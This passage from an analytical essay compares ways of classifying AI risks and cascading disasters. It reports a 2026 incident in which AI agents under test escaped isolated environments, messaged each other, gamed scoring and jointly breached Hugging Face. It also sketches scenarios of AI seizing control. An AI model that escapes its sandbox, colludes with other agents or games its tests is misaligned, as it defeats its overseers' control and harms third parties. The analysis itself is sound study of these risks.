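Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a complement to the other two perspectives, so this isn't an error on their part. The problem arises when someone uses the three perspectives as categories for sorting scenarios. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that the category would have vague boundaries.

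The line between misuse and accident is also unclear, because of negligence. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent disasters somewhere between the two. Another, Rohin Shah, thinks "accident" already suggests blame when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The commenters are partly arguing about blame, which people can disagree about even when they agree on every step that led to a crash.

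The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The report notes that the EU's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm, so "systemic risk" describes a cause in the report and the size of an outcome in the Act.

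The three headings sort risks by cause, but some of the categories under them are kinds of harm. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. As on Meta's list, an accidental release from an AI-run laboratory has no place under the biological heading, so a reader would have to look for it under malfunctions.

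The top-level headings overlap as well. Bengio and colleagues treat automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without checking it, as a risk to autonomy and therefore as systemic. They put fabricated information and misleading advice under malfunctions. If a patient dies because a doctor followed an AI system's wrong advice without checking it, the death fits both headings. Correct advice would have done no harm, and checking would probably have caught the error.

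### Who acted, and what they intended

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort risks by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those people formed a unified group and whether they acted deliberately. They arrange these questions in a decision tree, borrowing from the fault trees safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure.

The first question in the tree is whether an identifiable group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. If so, the next question is whether the creators expected a major effect on society. If they didn't, the harm was "bigger than expected" (Type 2). If they expected a major effect but no substantial risk, it was "worse than expected" (Type 3). If they foresaw the risk but didn't intend any harm, they showed willful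 indifference (Type 4). If they intended harm, it was state weaponisation (Type 6) if they were acting for a state and criminal weaponisation (Type 5) if they weren't.

Every question has a yes or no answer, so the six types leave no gaps. Critch and Russell point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive, but useless. They argue that a taxonomy is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

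Type 1 arguably does the former. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. No single firm caused or intended the crash. Critch and Russell criticise the earlier grid of timings and sources because it assumes a system's creators share one intention, which leaves no place for a case like this.

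Asking about creators causes a problem in their own tree. They illustrate criminal weaponisation (Type 5) with software for delivery drones that somebody repurposes to carry explosives. The company that wrote the software didn't intend to harm anyone, so a user who followed the tree literally would never reach Type 5. The case would fall under Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the company had expected, and Type 2 explicitly includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. The example can fit Type 5 if the criminal who altered the software counts as its creator, but then the software has two creators, and the user has to decide whose intentions to ask about.

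A later paper makes a good test of whether causes can sort scenarios by themselves. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only futures in which AI contributes to the killing of all or almost all humans. With the outcome fixed, nothing except the cause can distinguish one class from another. They ask whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, who. They give one story for each of the five answers:

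- Unintentional: robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and most people starve.
- Intentional, by states: governments program fleets of military drones to attack whenever a rival crosses a line. One automatic response triggers another until there is a global war.
- Intentional, by institutions: robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a lethal pathogen, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine, and the bargaining fails.
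- Intentional, by individuals: groups that want humanity dead rehearse with their AI systems in simulated worlds, then carry out the attack.
- Intentional, by AI: a social media system obtains a more capable AI system, and together they seize control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A war follows, and they later harvest the surviving humans for materials.

An outcome list would put all five stories under extinction or near-extinction. It would not show that the first involves farmland and the fourth involves terrorists, so sorting by cause adds information.

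The classes still overlap. Critch and Tsimerman say that any such event falls into "at least one" class, and that a user can remove the overlaps by choosing the earliest class that fits. They also count the whole event as intentional even if someone intended to kill only some people. They compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also guilty of murdering bystanders.

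Those two rules are hard to apply to the story about AI. A war between people who accept the machines' rule and people who reject it kills a large portion of humanity before the machines kill the survivors. The soldiers on both sides presumably meant to kill each other. If the final extermination counts as a result of that war, the story belongs in one of the human classes, because human intentions come earlier in the list. If the extermination is a separate act, the story belongs where the paper puts it. The story about the robotics company has a similar problem, since the company released its pathogen only after governments had attacked the industry, and states come before institutions in the list. Even with one outcome and a single question about intent, a user has to decide which of several killers matters most.

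### Causes and domains at MIT

The largest attempt to combine these schemes separates causes from effects. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The team found 17,288 distinct records by searching academic and preprint databases, following citations and consulting experts. Reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions which records to show next and helped them judge when to stop. They assessed 91 documents in full, kept 43, and later added another 31 from recommendations. The team copied out each category and subcategory of risk from these documents, keeping the original wording and presentation as far as possible.

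Some of the documents described how, when or why a risk might emerge, and others described particular hazards and harms without exploring their causes. The causal headings often didn't fit specific harms and were too broad to identify them, so the team built two taxonomies. For each, they took an existing scheme, tried to sort the entries with it, revised it where entries didn't fit, and repeated the process. The causal taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's grid, and the domain taxonomy started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and co-authors.

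The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by the entity that causes it, whether the result is intended, and when it occurs.

| Question | Main answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%, human 38% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13% | 25% |

(The 30% is what the two published figures for intent leave over. The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding, and the paper elsewhere gives the human share as 37%.)

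The team coded 1,480 entries, or 86%, in this way. Another 136 didn't contain enough information, and the team discarded 87 that didn't fit its definition of a risk. One of these said only "Governance - Regulation", without explaining how regulation was the danger. These figures leave 22 entries unaccounted for. The paper also mentions descriptions that were too broad to code, such as damage to political and economic institutions. That outcome is clear, but the description gives no cause, so a causal taxonomy can't classify it.

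Slattery and colleagues call the answers to each question mutually exclusive, which is true only because "Other" is one of the answers. The coder enters "Other" for timing if a risk arises both before and after deployment, or if the source gives no timing. Likewise, "Other" for entity covers both harms that arise from people and AI systems interacting and harms whose cause the original author left vague. Somebody who searches the database for risks with two causes will therefore find them mixed in with badly described ones.

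The percentages are also easy to misuse. They measure how often each kind of risk appears in risk lists, and popular risks appear in many lists. The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they also suggest that regulators could address the 37% of risks from human decisions through training requirements and the 42% from AI systems through technical standards. A regulator who divided a budget in those proportions would be funding risks by how often they are listed. A single reviewer coded each existing risk, and nobody has formally tested whether independent users would code a new one the same way.

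The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the team placed 1,506 entries, or 87%, in it. The paper presents it as a classification by effects, but only two domains consist mainly of outcomes: "discrimination and toxicity" and "socioeconomic and environmental harm". The subdomains of the second also include competition between developers and failures of governance, which are causes.

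The other domains are mechanisms or mix outcomes with their causes. "Privacy and security" combines a harm, the loss of privacy, with the software vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. "Misinformation" is an effect, but people usually worry about it because of what misled people might do. "Human-computer interaction" is a setting that contains one clear outcome, the loss of human agency. "Malicious actors and misuse" is named after a mechanism. "AI safety, failures and limitations" mostly describes faulty or dangerous properties of systems.

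Suppose a health official wants every entry about AI-assisted pandemics. Some will be under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, in the domain for malicious actors. Others may be under dangerous capabilities, in the domain for AI safety, which covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. The official has to know what would cause a pandemic to find its entry. The domains can overlap by design, but coders put each entry only in the most relevant one, so the official has to look in both.

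### What causes are good for

The best argument for sorting by cause is that it shows what people can change. Knowing only that an Uber car killed a pedestrian isn't enough to prevent the next death. If the vision system had failed, the company would have needed better sensors or software. But engineers had disabled the brake, so the immediate remedy was to switch it back on. The longer-term remedy was regulation or legal liability strong enough to outweigh the pressure to look competitive.

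For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues can match different remedies to each source of risk. They propose restricting access to the most dangerous models to limit malicious use, international coordination to slow a race, audits and better information security for careless organisations, and technical research on control for rogue AIs. A heading such as "mass death from disease" brings to mind vaccines and hospital beds, which help whatever the cause, but a developer can't use it to decide what to do before releasing a model. Meta starts with outcomes, but it still has to work back from them to a capability before it can test anything.

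Sorting by cause is difficult in practice because people disagree about causes, sometimes for a very long time. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the First World War. Commentators first blamed the Uber crash on the car's failure to see the victim, which was the obvious explanation until investigators examined the evidence, so anyone who classified the crash in its first week would have got the cause wrong.

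Scenarios that haven't happened yet can't be investigated, and many of the schemes depend on what people will intend or expect. Critch and Russell describe a company whose automated testing system learns to attract users by making them cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the managers never find a convenient time to act. An outside auditor can't make sense of the system and finds no fault. Critch and Russell classify this as willful indifference, and a reader who knows the whole story will agree, but the auditor could not have told it apart from a product that was merely worse than expected. People may also dispute a count of deaths or dollars lost after a disaster, but counting them doesn't require working out what anyone was thinking.

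Each cause has causes of its own. Engineers had disabled the brake because they feared for their unit, whose prospects depended on a competitive market that regulators had left largely alone. That last step is a guess, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that weak regulators are often the main obstacle to structural fixes. The facts of the crash don't settle which of these causes is the real one. An analyst who stops early will report an accident, while one who keeps going will eventually find incentives behind almost anything, and then "structural" no longer distinguishes one case from another. The right place to stop depends on who is asking, since a car designer can stop at the brake but a legislator has to look further back.

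### A scenario with two causes

Suppose a developer is racing a competitor and skips a test that would have shown its model can help people make pathogens. After release, a criminal uses the model to make one, and the epidemic kills several million people. Suppose also that both steps were necessary, because the developer would have blocked such requests if it had run the test, and nobody else was going to make the pathogen.

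An outcome list has one heading for this, mass death from disease. Most of the causal schemes have two.

| Scheme | The developer's part | The criminal's part |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before deployment | On purpose, after deployment |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Structure | Misuse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Malicious use |
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Criminal weaponisation |
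| Slattery and colleagues | Human, unintentional, before deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, if a missing safeguard counts as one | Malicious use |

Asking what would have prevented the disaster doesn't identify a single cause, because removing either the criminal or the developer's haste would have been enough. It also makes no sense to ask which cause contributed more, since every death depended on both. A list of causes fails here for the same reason that a list of outcomes fails when one fault leads to both a war and a famine, because the scheme allows only one heading and the scenario has two features that qualify.

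The problem may well be more common when sorting by cause. A disaster can easily have only one kind of harm worth listing, but it rarely has only one cause, since somebody has to make a dangerous thing possible and somebody or something has to set it off. Recording several features of each scenario, as Chin does with seven dimensions, avoids having to choose, but it produces a description of the scenario instead of a single place on a list.

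A cruder scheme can place the case in a single category. If the epidemic killed nearly everyone, it would count as intentional killing by individuals under Critch and Tsimerman's questions, because the criminal meant to kill and the developer did not. The classification would omit the developer's haste, even though a regulator could probably have dealt with the developer more easily than the police could have found the criminal.

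## Tracing a scenario that crosses several categories

In the last example, two causes led to one kind of harm, an epidemic. A scenario can also start with one fault that leads to harms in different categories. People tend to call any such scenario a cascade, but the word covers at least four causal structures, and a measure that works against one may do nothing against another.

### Four structures called cascades

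In a chain, one event causes a second, which causes a third. On 28 September 2003, a line carrying electricity from Switzerland into Italy overheated, touched a tree and shut down. Its load shifted to other lines, which shut down too, and about 56 million people lost power. If the other lines had carried the extra load, the first failure would have affected very few people.

With a common cause, one event produces several harms, none of which causes the others. For example, a flood might ruin a harvest and wash away a road, and protecting the crop would not prevent the damage to the road.

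Unrelated events can also coincide and make each other worse. *What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) gives the example of an earthquake during a period of intense cold. Neither causes the other, but people who lose their homes in the earthquake are in more danger because of the cold.

Finally, many small losses can gradually reduce a society's ability to cope, until a minor event causes it to collapse. That event determines when the collapse happens, but it would not have caused one without the earlier losses.

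A single disaster can combine several of these. According to Alexander and Pescaroli, the earthquake that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 killed about 100 people, and the tsunami it caused killed at least 19,360. The tsunami also flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant, which released radiation. These events form a chain, but the plant's two power sources also failed from a common cause, because the earthquake cut the outside supply and the tsunami it caused then disabled the backup generators.

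Disaster researchers define the word more narrowly. Pescaroli and Alexander wrote in 2015 that a cascading disaster is an extreme event whose effects grow over time and generate "unexpected secondary events of strong impact", as quoted in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Disasters*. The secondary events tend to be at least as serious as the original one, as the tsunami was, so a storm with a few minor knock-on effects would not qualify. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Cascading) Impacts*, which credits the same 2015 paper, includes sequences that begin with a technological or human failure as well as those with a natural trigger.

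Alexander and Pescaroli also list five kinds of complex disaster:

- Compound risks: extreme events that interact, or that merely coincide.
- Interacting risks: one natural process sets off another, as when an earthquake causes landslides.
- Interconnected risks: natural and human systems affect each other, as when floods caused fires and explosions at industrial sites in Texas in 2017.
- Cascading impacts: disruption of critical infrastructure and the organisations closely tied to it.
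- Complex disasters: any mixture of the others.

This scheme mostly sorts disasters by the systems they pass through, rather than by how their causes are related. Coinciding events fall under compound risks, but common causes have no heading. Neither does slow accumulation, although the two researchers think that existing vulnerability is the main component of any risk. The Japanese disaster would fit at least three of the five headings. Pescaroli and Alexander (2018), in *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks*, had warned a year earlier against using these terms superficially or ambiguously, and the warning still seems necessary.

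Classifying the links is more useful for drawing a causal pathway. Gill and Malamud (2016) distinguish three kinds in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*. One hazard can trigger another, as an earthquake triggers a landslide. It can make another more likely without triggering it, as drought does with wildfire. Or something can strengthen or weaken the link between two other events, which they call catalysis or impedance. For example, clearing the trees from a hillside strengthens the link between heavy rain and landslides. They use "cascade" for a whole network of such links, which could contain any of the four structures.

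### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why small faults spread in some systems, using two properties: complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. Coupling is tight when steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can pause the process to think. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several small failures will eventually combine into an accident, however well people run it. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often, and contrasted them with accidents in which parts fail in a sequence that engineers had foreseen.

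An electricity grid is tightly coupled, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Relations between governments are usually less so, because leaders can wait, ask for proof or telephone each other. If a fault in a grid leads to a political crisis, the crisis takes place outside the kind of system Perrow had in mind, so his account gives no reason to think that the next step is inevitable.

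### Slow accumulation and existential risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies the idea of slow accumulation to AI. She argues that most writing about existential risk from AI assumes a decisive pathway, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. In Bostrom's thought experiment, for example, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. On the accumulative pathway, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

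Kasirzadeh compares the two using systems analysis, which treats the world as a set of connected parts and traces how a disturbance moves through them. An initial disturbance, such as a software error, spreads along the connections between parts. It may then grow, either because one AI system builds on another's faulty output or because the effects loop back to their source. If it pushes the system past a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. She concentrates on the economic, political and military parts of the world system.

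The decisive pathway has a single source, a misaligned superintelligence that can reach every important part of the system. Each gain in its computing power makes the next gain easier, and nothing counteracts this growth. In the accumulative pathway, many sources each disturb a cluster of institutions. These disturbances amplify each other while society becomes less able to correct itself.

Her illustration is a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, disinformation has made rational public debate almost impossible, and household devices give criminals a way to attack infrastructure. The collapse then proceeds as follows:

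1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets that AI manipulation had already weakened crash.
3. The losses lead to protests and riots, and distrust left over from years of disinformation obstructs attempts to restore order.
4. AI systems whose errors used to be minor fail more seriously in the disturbed conditions, including in healthcare and communications.
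5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts escalate into larger wars.

The first step fits the hypothesis badly. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a society once it is fragile. But a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion contributed. A better test would be a small shock that society could have handled in 2025 but not in 2040.

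The main objection is that societies recover between shocks. Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, which is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanently ending civilisation. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but weaker evidence that it can be permanent, since the world economy shrank in 2020 and grew again in 2021. Global connections also allow help to spread, as happened with vaccines.

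Her model allows for local recoveries, so the disagreement is about whether damage builds up faster than people repair it. Suppose each shock destroys 10 units of a society's capacity to cope, and people repair half of the total damage before the next shock. The damage is 10 units after the first shock, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and it never exceeds 20. In general, if each shock does damage *d* and people repair a share *r* of the total between shocks, the damage approaches a ceiling of *d*/*r*. If society can survive at that ceiling, shocks can continue for centuries without causing a collapse.

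If the share repaired falls from a half to a tenth, however, the ceiling rises from 20 units to 100. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on recovery getting weaker, or on shocks getting larger or more frequent. Kasirzadeh does say that society becomes less able to correct itself as impacts accumulate. She gives reasons to think this is possible but no measurements, and she proposes simulations as a next step. The accumulative pathway is coherent and possible, but the quantity that matters most, how much recovery weakens, is not yet known.

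### The grid case

The grid case is an invented scenario, and its round numbers are not estimates. Several electricity operators competing to cut costs all adopt the same AI system for dispatch, which means deciding from minute to minute which power stations run and how much they supply. They skip thorough testing because it would delay the savings. Then a heatwave pushes demand beyond the levels tested, and the system fails at every operator at once.

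The blackout kills 2,000 people. The government mistakes the failure for a cyberattack and wrongly blames a rival state. The war that follows kills 300,000. Clinics and water treatment plants have also stopped working, and a natural epidemic kills 50,000. If each death counts once, under its immediate cause, the total is 352,000.

A directed graph represents a scenario like this as a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an event or condition, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The grid case has nine points and eight arrows:

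```
competition → shared, poorly tested AI → failure everywhere ← heatwave
failure everywhere → blackout (2,000 deaths)
blackout → rival state wrongly blamed → war (300,000 deaths)
blackout → clinics and water treatment stop → epidemic (50,000 deaths)
```

The table marks the outcome categories and mechanisms that the graph touches.

| Point | Outcome category | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | None | Competitive pressure |
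| Shared, poorly tested AI | None | Design fault, careless testing, reliance on one product |
| Heatwave | None | Natural hazard |
| Failure everywhere | None | Malfunction with a common cause |
| Blackout | Infrastructure failure | Loss of control over supply and demand |
| Rival state wrongly blamed | None | Human misjudgement |
| War | War | Deliberate attack by states |
| Clinics and water treatment stop | Infrastructure failure | Dependence on electricity |
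| Epidemic | Mass death from disease | Natural infection |

The graph includes three outcome categories and most of the mechanisms that the causal schemes distinguish. It lacks two familiar mechanisms, since nobody misuses the AI system and the system doesn't pursue goals of its own. Some hybrid categories seem to apply but don't. The epidemic is natural, so it doesn't belong under "engineered pandemic", and the government went to war over a cyberattack that never happened. Putting the whole case under a single heading would require a rule for choosing among the categories.

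The scenario contains all four structures. The blackout leads to the false accusation and then to the war in a chain. The shared AI system is a common cause, as the earthquake was at Fukushima. If each operator had used different software, a failure at one would probably have left the others running, but the shared system removed that protection. The blackout is also a common cause of the war and the epidemic. Even if diplomats had prevented the war, the water would still have been unsafe.

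The graph has no arrow between the war and the epidemic, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Real wars drive people into crowded camps and interrupt repairs, and disease weakens armies and populations, so the two harms would soon make each other worse, even though they began separately. The risk of a blackout may also have built up slowly. Perhaps each operator's switch to the new system was harmless by itself, and a heatwave could black out the whole country only after the last operator had switched.

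The blackout accounts for only about 0.6% of the deaths, and the rest follow decisions or conditions that have little to do with AI. A critic could reasonably say that the war was a political disaster that the dispatch system only triggered. Somebody else could reply that the war would not have happened without the failure.

### The Hugging Face breach

Several causes can also combine to produce one outcome, unlike in the grid case, where the effects spread from a single event. This happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that can use tools and take many steps to complete a task. The break-in killed nobody and was far below any threshold for catastrophe.

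According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had placed the agents in environments meant to have no internet access. The agents found a way out and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, copying four private code repositories and obtaining limited internal data.

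Some of the causes were technical. The test environments all relied on one supporting service, and unknown security flaws in that service provided a way around the isolation. OpenAI also found that forms of cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, because models were sometimes rewarded for finding unintended ways to finish a task. The test itself included tasks that may have been impossible, which left agents little to do except look for another way to pass.

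Other causes came from how the agents interacted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a member of Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this cooperation.

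The breach also had organisational causes. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff on call traced suspicious activity to a test run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took a compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had understood the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more gently, writing that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

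CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security. The company also attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That explanation omits the decision in June to let a test continue, which was the cause a manager could most easily have changed.

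Perrow's account fits the breach fairly well, since separate weaknesses combined in a way that OpenAI had not expected. But the process was coupled loosely enough that people had several weeks to stop it, and a different decision might well have been enough.

The two investigations give different accounts of why hundreds of agents attacked another company, even though the record is unusually complete. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce passing answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check.

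Both accounts have limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read very long transcripts, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Its review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so almost all the evidence for the organisational causes comes from OpenAI, the company that made the decisions.

### Evidence for an arrow

An arrow means that one event made another more likely, not just that it came first. The best evidence comes from changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect changes. After the breach, OpenAI built a new test of how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task. When it gave them the instructions and software setup that ordinary ChatGPT customers get, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. That strongly supports an arrow from the stripped-down test setup to the attack, though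 OpenAI ran the experiment itself.

A statistical association is weaker evidence. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This fits OpenAI's view that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. But unsolved tasks are also hard, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the exchange the longer they worked. The association alone can't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of time spent working.

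Investigators can also ask what would have happened if an earlier cause had been absent. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is evidence that weak monitoring contributed to the breach, but the company expanded that monitoring after learning what to look for, so it may be overstating how early it could have caught the agents.

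Nobody can run an experiment on the grid case, so the evidence has to come from precedent and knowledge of how the parts work. Such evidence can be quite good for natural hazards. Gill and Malamud's *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards* (2014) identified 90 ways in which one of 21 hazards can trigger another or make it more likely, and noted case studies for 74 of them. It had no case study for the other 16, even though the field has centuries of records.

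The arrow from the blackout to the failure of clinics has fairly strong support. Alexander and Pescaroli note that long power failures over a wide area affect water, sewerage, telecommunications, fuel and food storage. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, extended power cuts and cold weather led to around 50 deaths. The strength of the arrow depends on how long the power is off. British hospitals must have generators and 11 days' supply of diesel, so a week without electricity should not close them. But Alexander and Pescaroli write that few of these generators are adequately tested, and few can run at full speed for long. The next arrow, from closed clinics and untreated water to 50,000 deaths, also requires a dangerous infection to be present and the emergency response to fail.

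The Hugging Face breach lends some support to the idea that people may not know who is behind an attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July. The incident shows that a capable organisation can take days to recognise its own part in an attack, but not that a government would blame an innocent state, let alone go to war.

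The arrow from the blackout to the war is the weakest. Alexander and Pescaroli put the rate of wide-area power failures at about one a year worldwide, which makes roughly 20 in two decades, and none of them started a war between states. This is only weak evidence against the arrow, because even if each blackout had a 14% chance of starting a war, a run of 20 without one would still happen about one time in 20. Few of those blackouts led anyone to accuse a rival, so they are also poor precedents for this scenario.

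An arrow may therefore mean only that one event could lead to another, and a story made of such arrows can be plausible at every step without being probable. The probability of the whole pathway is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. The grid case has five arrows between competition and war. If each step in a pathway of that length had a 50% chance of happening, the first event would have about a 3% chance of leading to the last. Even at 90% a step, the chance would be about 59%. Adding a detail can make a story more convincing because it explains how one event led to the next, but it can never make the story more likely.

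The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction, because an outcome can be likely even if one detailed pathway to it is unlikely. A blackout could lead to war without any false accusation if a rival took advantage of it, and a false accusation could follow a real cyberattack. Someone who finds the accusation in the grid case far-fetched has a good reason to doubt that particular story, but has learned very little about how likely the war is.

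## Filing a scenario that fits several categories

The grid case fits three outcome categories: infrastructure failure, war and mass death from disease. A list that allows only one category per scenario needs a filing rule, which is a stated rule for choosing among the categories a scenario fits. People often follow a rule without stating it, so two people can file the same scenario differently and have no way to settle who is right.

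### Four rules applied to the grid case

Filing by first cause is difficult, even though nothing else would have happened without that cause. The two points in the graph with no arrow leading into them, competition and the heatwave, aren't outcome categories, and they come first only because the drawing starts there. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method for finding the sources of a risk, in which people draw a diagram backwards from the risk by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" Here, the dispatch system failed because nobody had tested it at such high demand, and nobody had tested it because the operators wanted the savings quickly. Perhaps they could skip the tests because the law didn't require any, and then somebody has to ask why it didn't. The method is good for finding causes, but it has no natural end. As with the Uber crash, an engineer and a legislator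 would stop at different points.

Filing by first harm works better on an outcome list. The grid case then goes under infrastructure failure, since every other harm follows from the blackout. Two people would probably agree on this even if one had traced the causes further back than the other. The drawback is that the blackout itself killed only 2,000 of the 352,000 people who died, so the heading describes less than 1% of the deaths.

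Filing by last event gives two answers, because the blackout causes the war and the epidemic separately and neither leads to the other. A coder could break the tie by date, but the category would then depend on a difference in timing that doesn't affect what anyone could learn from the case. For example, the case would go under disease if the last patient died a week after the armistice, but under war if the patient died a week before it.

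Filing by largest loss puts the case under war, which caused 300,000 of the deaths, or 85%. That suits somebody who wants to rank scenarios by severity. But the case would be listed with invasions and missile crises, where an engineer who designs dispatch software is unlikely to look, and nothing in the heading would suggest that an AI system had failed. If an early ceasefire had held the war deaths to 40,000, the case would move to disease, although the AI fault would be the same. For a scenario that hasn't happened, the death tolls are guesses, so this rule makes the filing depend on the least certain numbers in the record.

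The remaining option is to use all three labels. Anyone who searches under infrastructure, war or disease will then find the case. The price is that the headings no longer add up to the number of scenarios, which matters as soon as somebody attaches probabilities to them. Three outcome labels also don't show that the blackout came first or that AI had anything to do with it. Splitting the case into three scenarios would keep the totals tidy but would lose the connection between them. (California's "single incident" wording could force a court to make much the same choice.)

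### One cause per death

Doctors and statisticians have dealt with this problem for much longer, because a death often has several causes and a table of deaths has to count each person once. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the international rules for choosing a cause. The basic rule, which WHO's *Cause of death* traces to a 1948 conference, is that the main tables should use the underlying cause. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), the manual for the current International Classification of Diseases, defines this as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death or, for a fatal injury, the accident or act of violence that caused it.

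The doctor writes the chain of events on a death certificate with four lines. The top line is for the condition that led directly to death, and each lower line is for the cause of the one above. A separate part is for other conditions that contributed. If somebody tripped on a carpet, broke a hip and died of pneumonia, the pneumonia goes at the top and the trip at the bottom. Coders treat the trip as the starting point because the doctor recorded nothing earlier, and nobody looks for earlier causes, such as how the carpet was laid.

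Some death certificates contain two causal chains. In one of WHO's examples, the pneumonia could have come from the broken hip or from heart failure, and the line below lists both tripping and diseased heart arteries. Coders follow whichever condition the doctor wrote first, so the same illnesses in the same patient can be coded in two ways. If the doctor wrote "hip fracture and heart failure", coders trace the death to tripping. If the doctor put heart failure first, they trace it to the diseased arteries.

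Coders also have to disregard vague entries, such as respiratory failure, when the certificate lists something more specific. A comparable rule for AI scenarios might exclude competition, because someone could list it as the starting point of nearly every scenario. Finally, coders check for special instructions that replace the starting point with a later condition. For example, when hardened arteries throughout the body led to diseased heart arteries and then to a heart attack, coders count the death as a heart attack.

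WHO classifies deaths by their underlying cause because public health measures save lives by breaking the chain of events that leads to harm, and the starting point is often a good place to break it. WHO acknowledges that some of its instructions may look wrong to a doctor, but asks countries not to correct them on their own, because even a local improvement would make national figures less comparable. The underlying cause of death is therefore partly a convention. WHO also wants coders to record every other condition on the certificate, so that researchers can study things like avoidable complications.

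The four-line form produces an interesting result for the grid case:

| Line | War deaths | Epidemic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | War | Epidemic |
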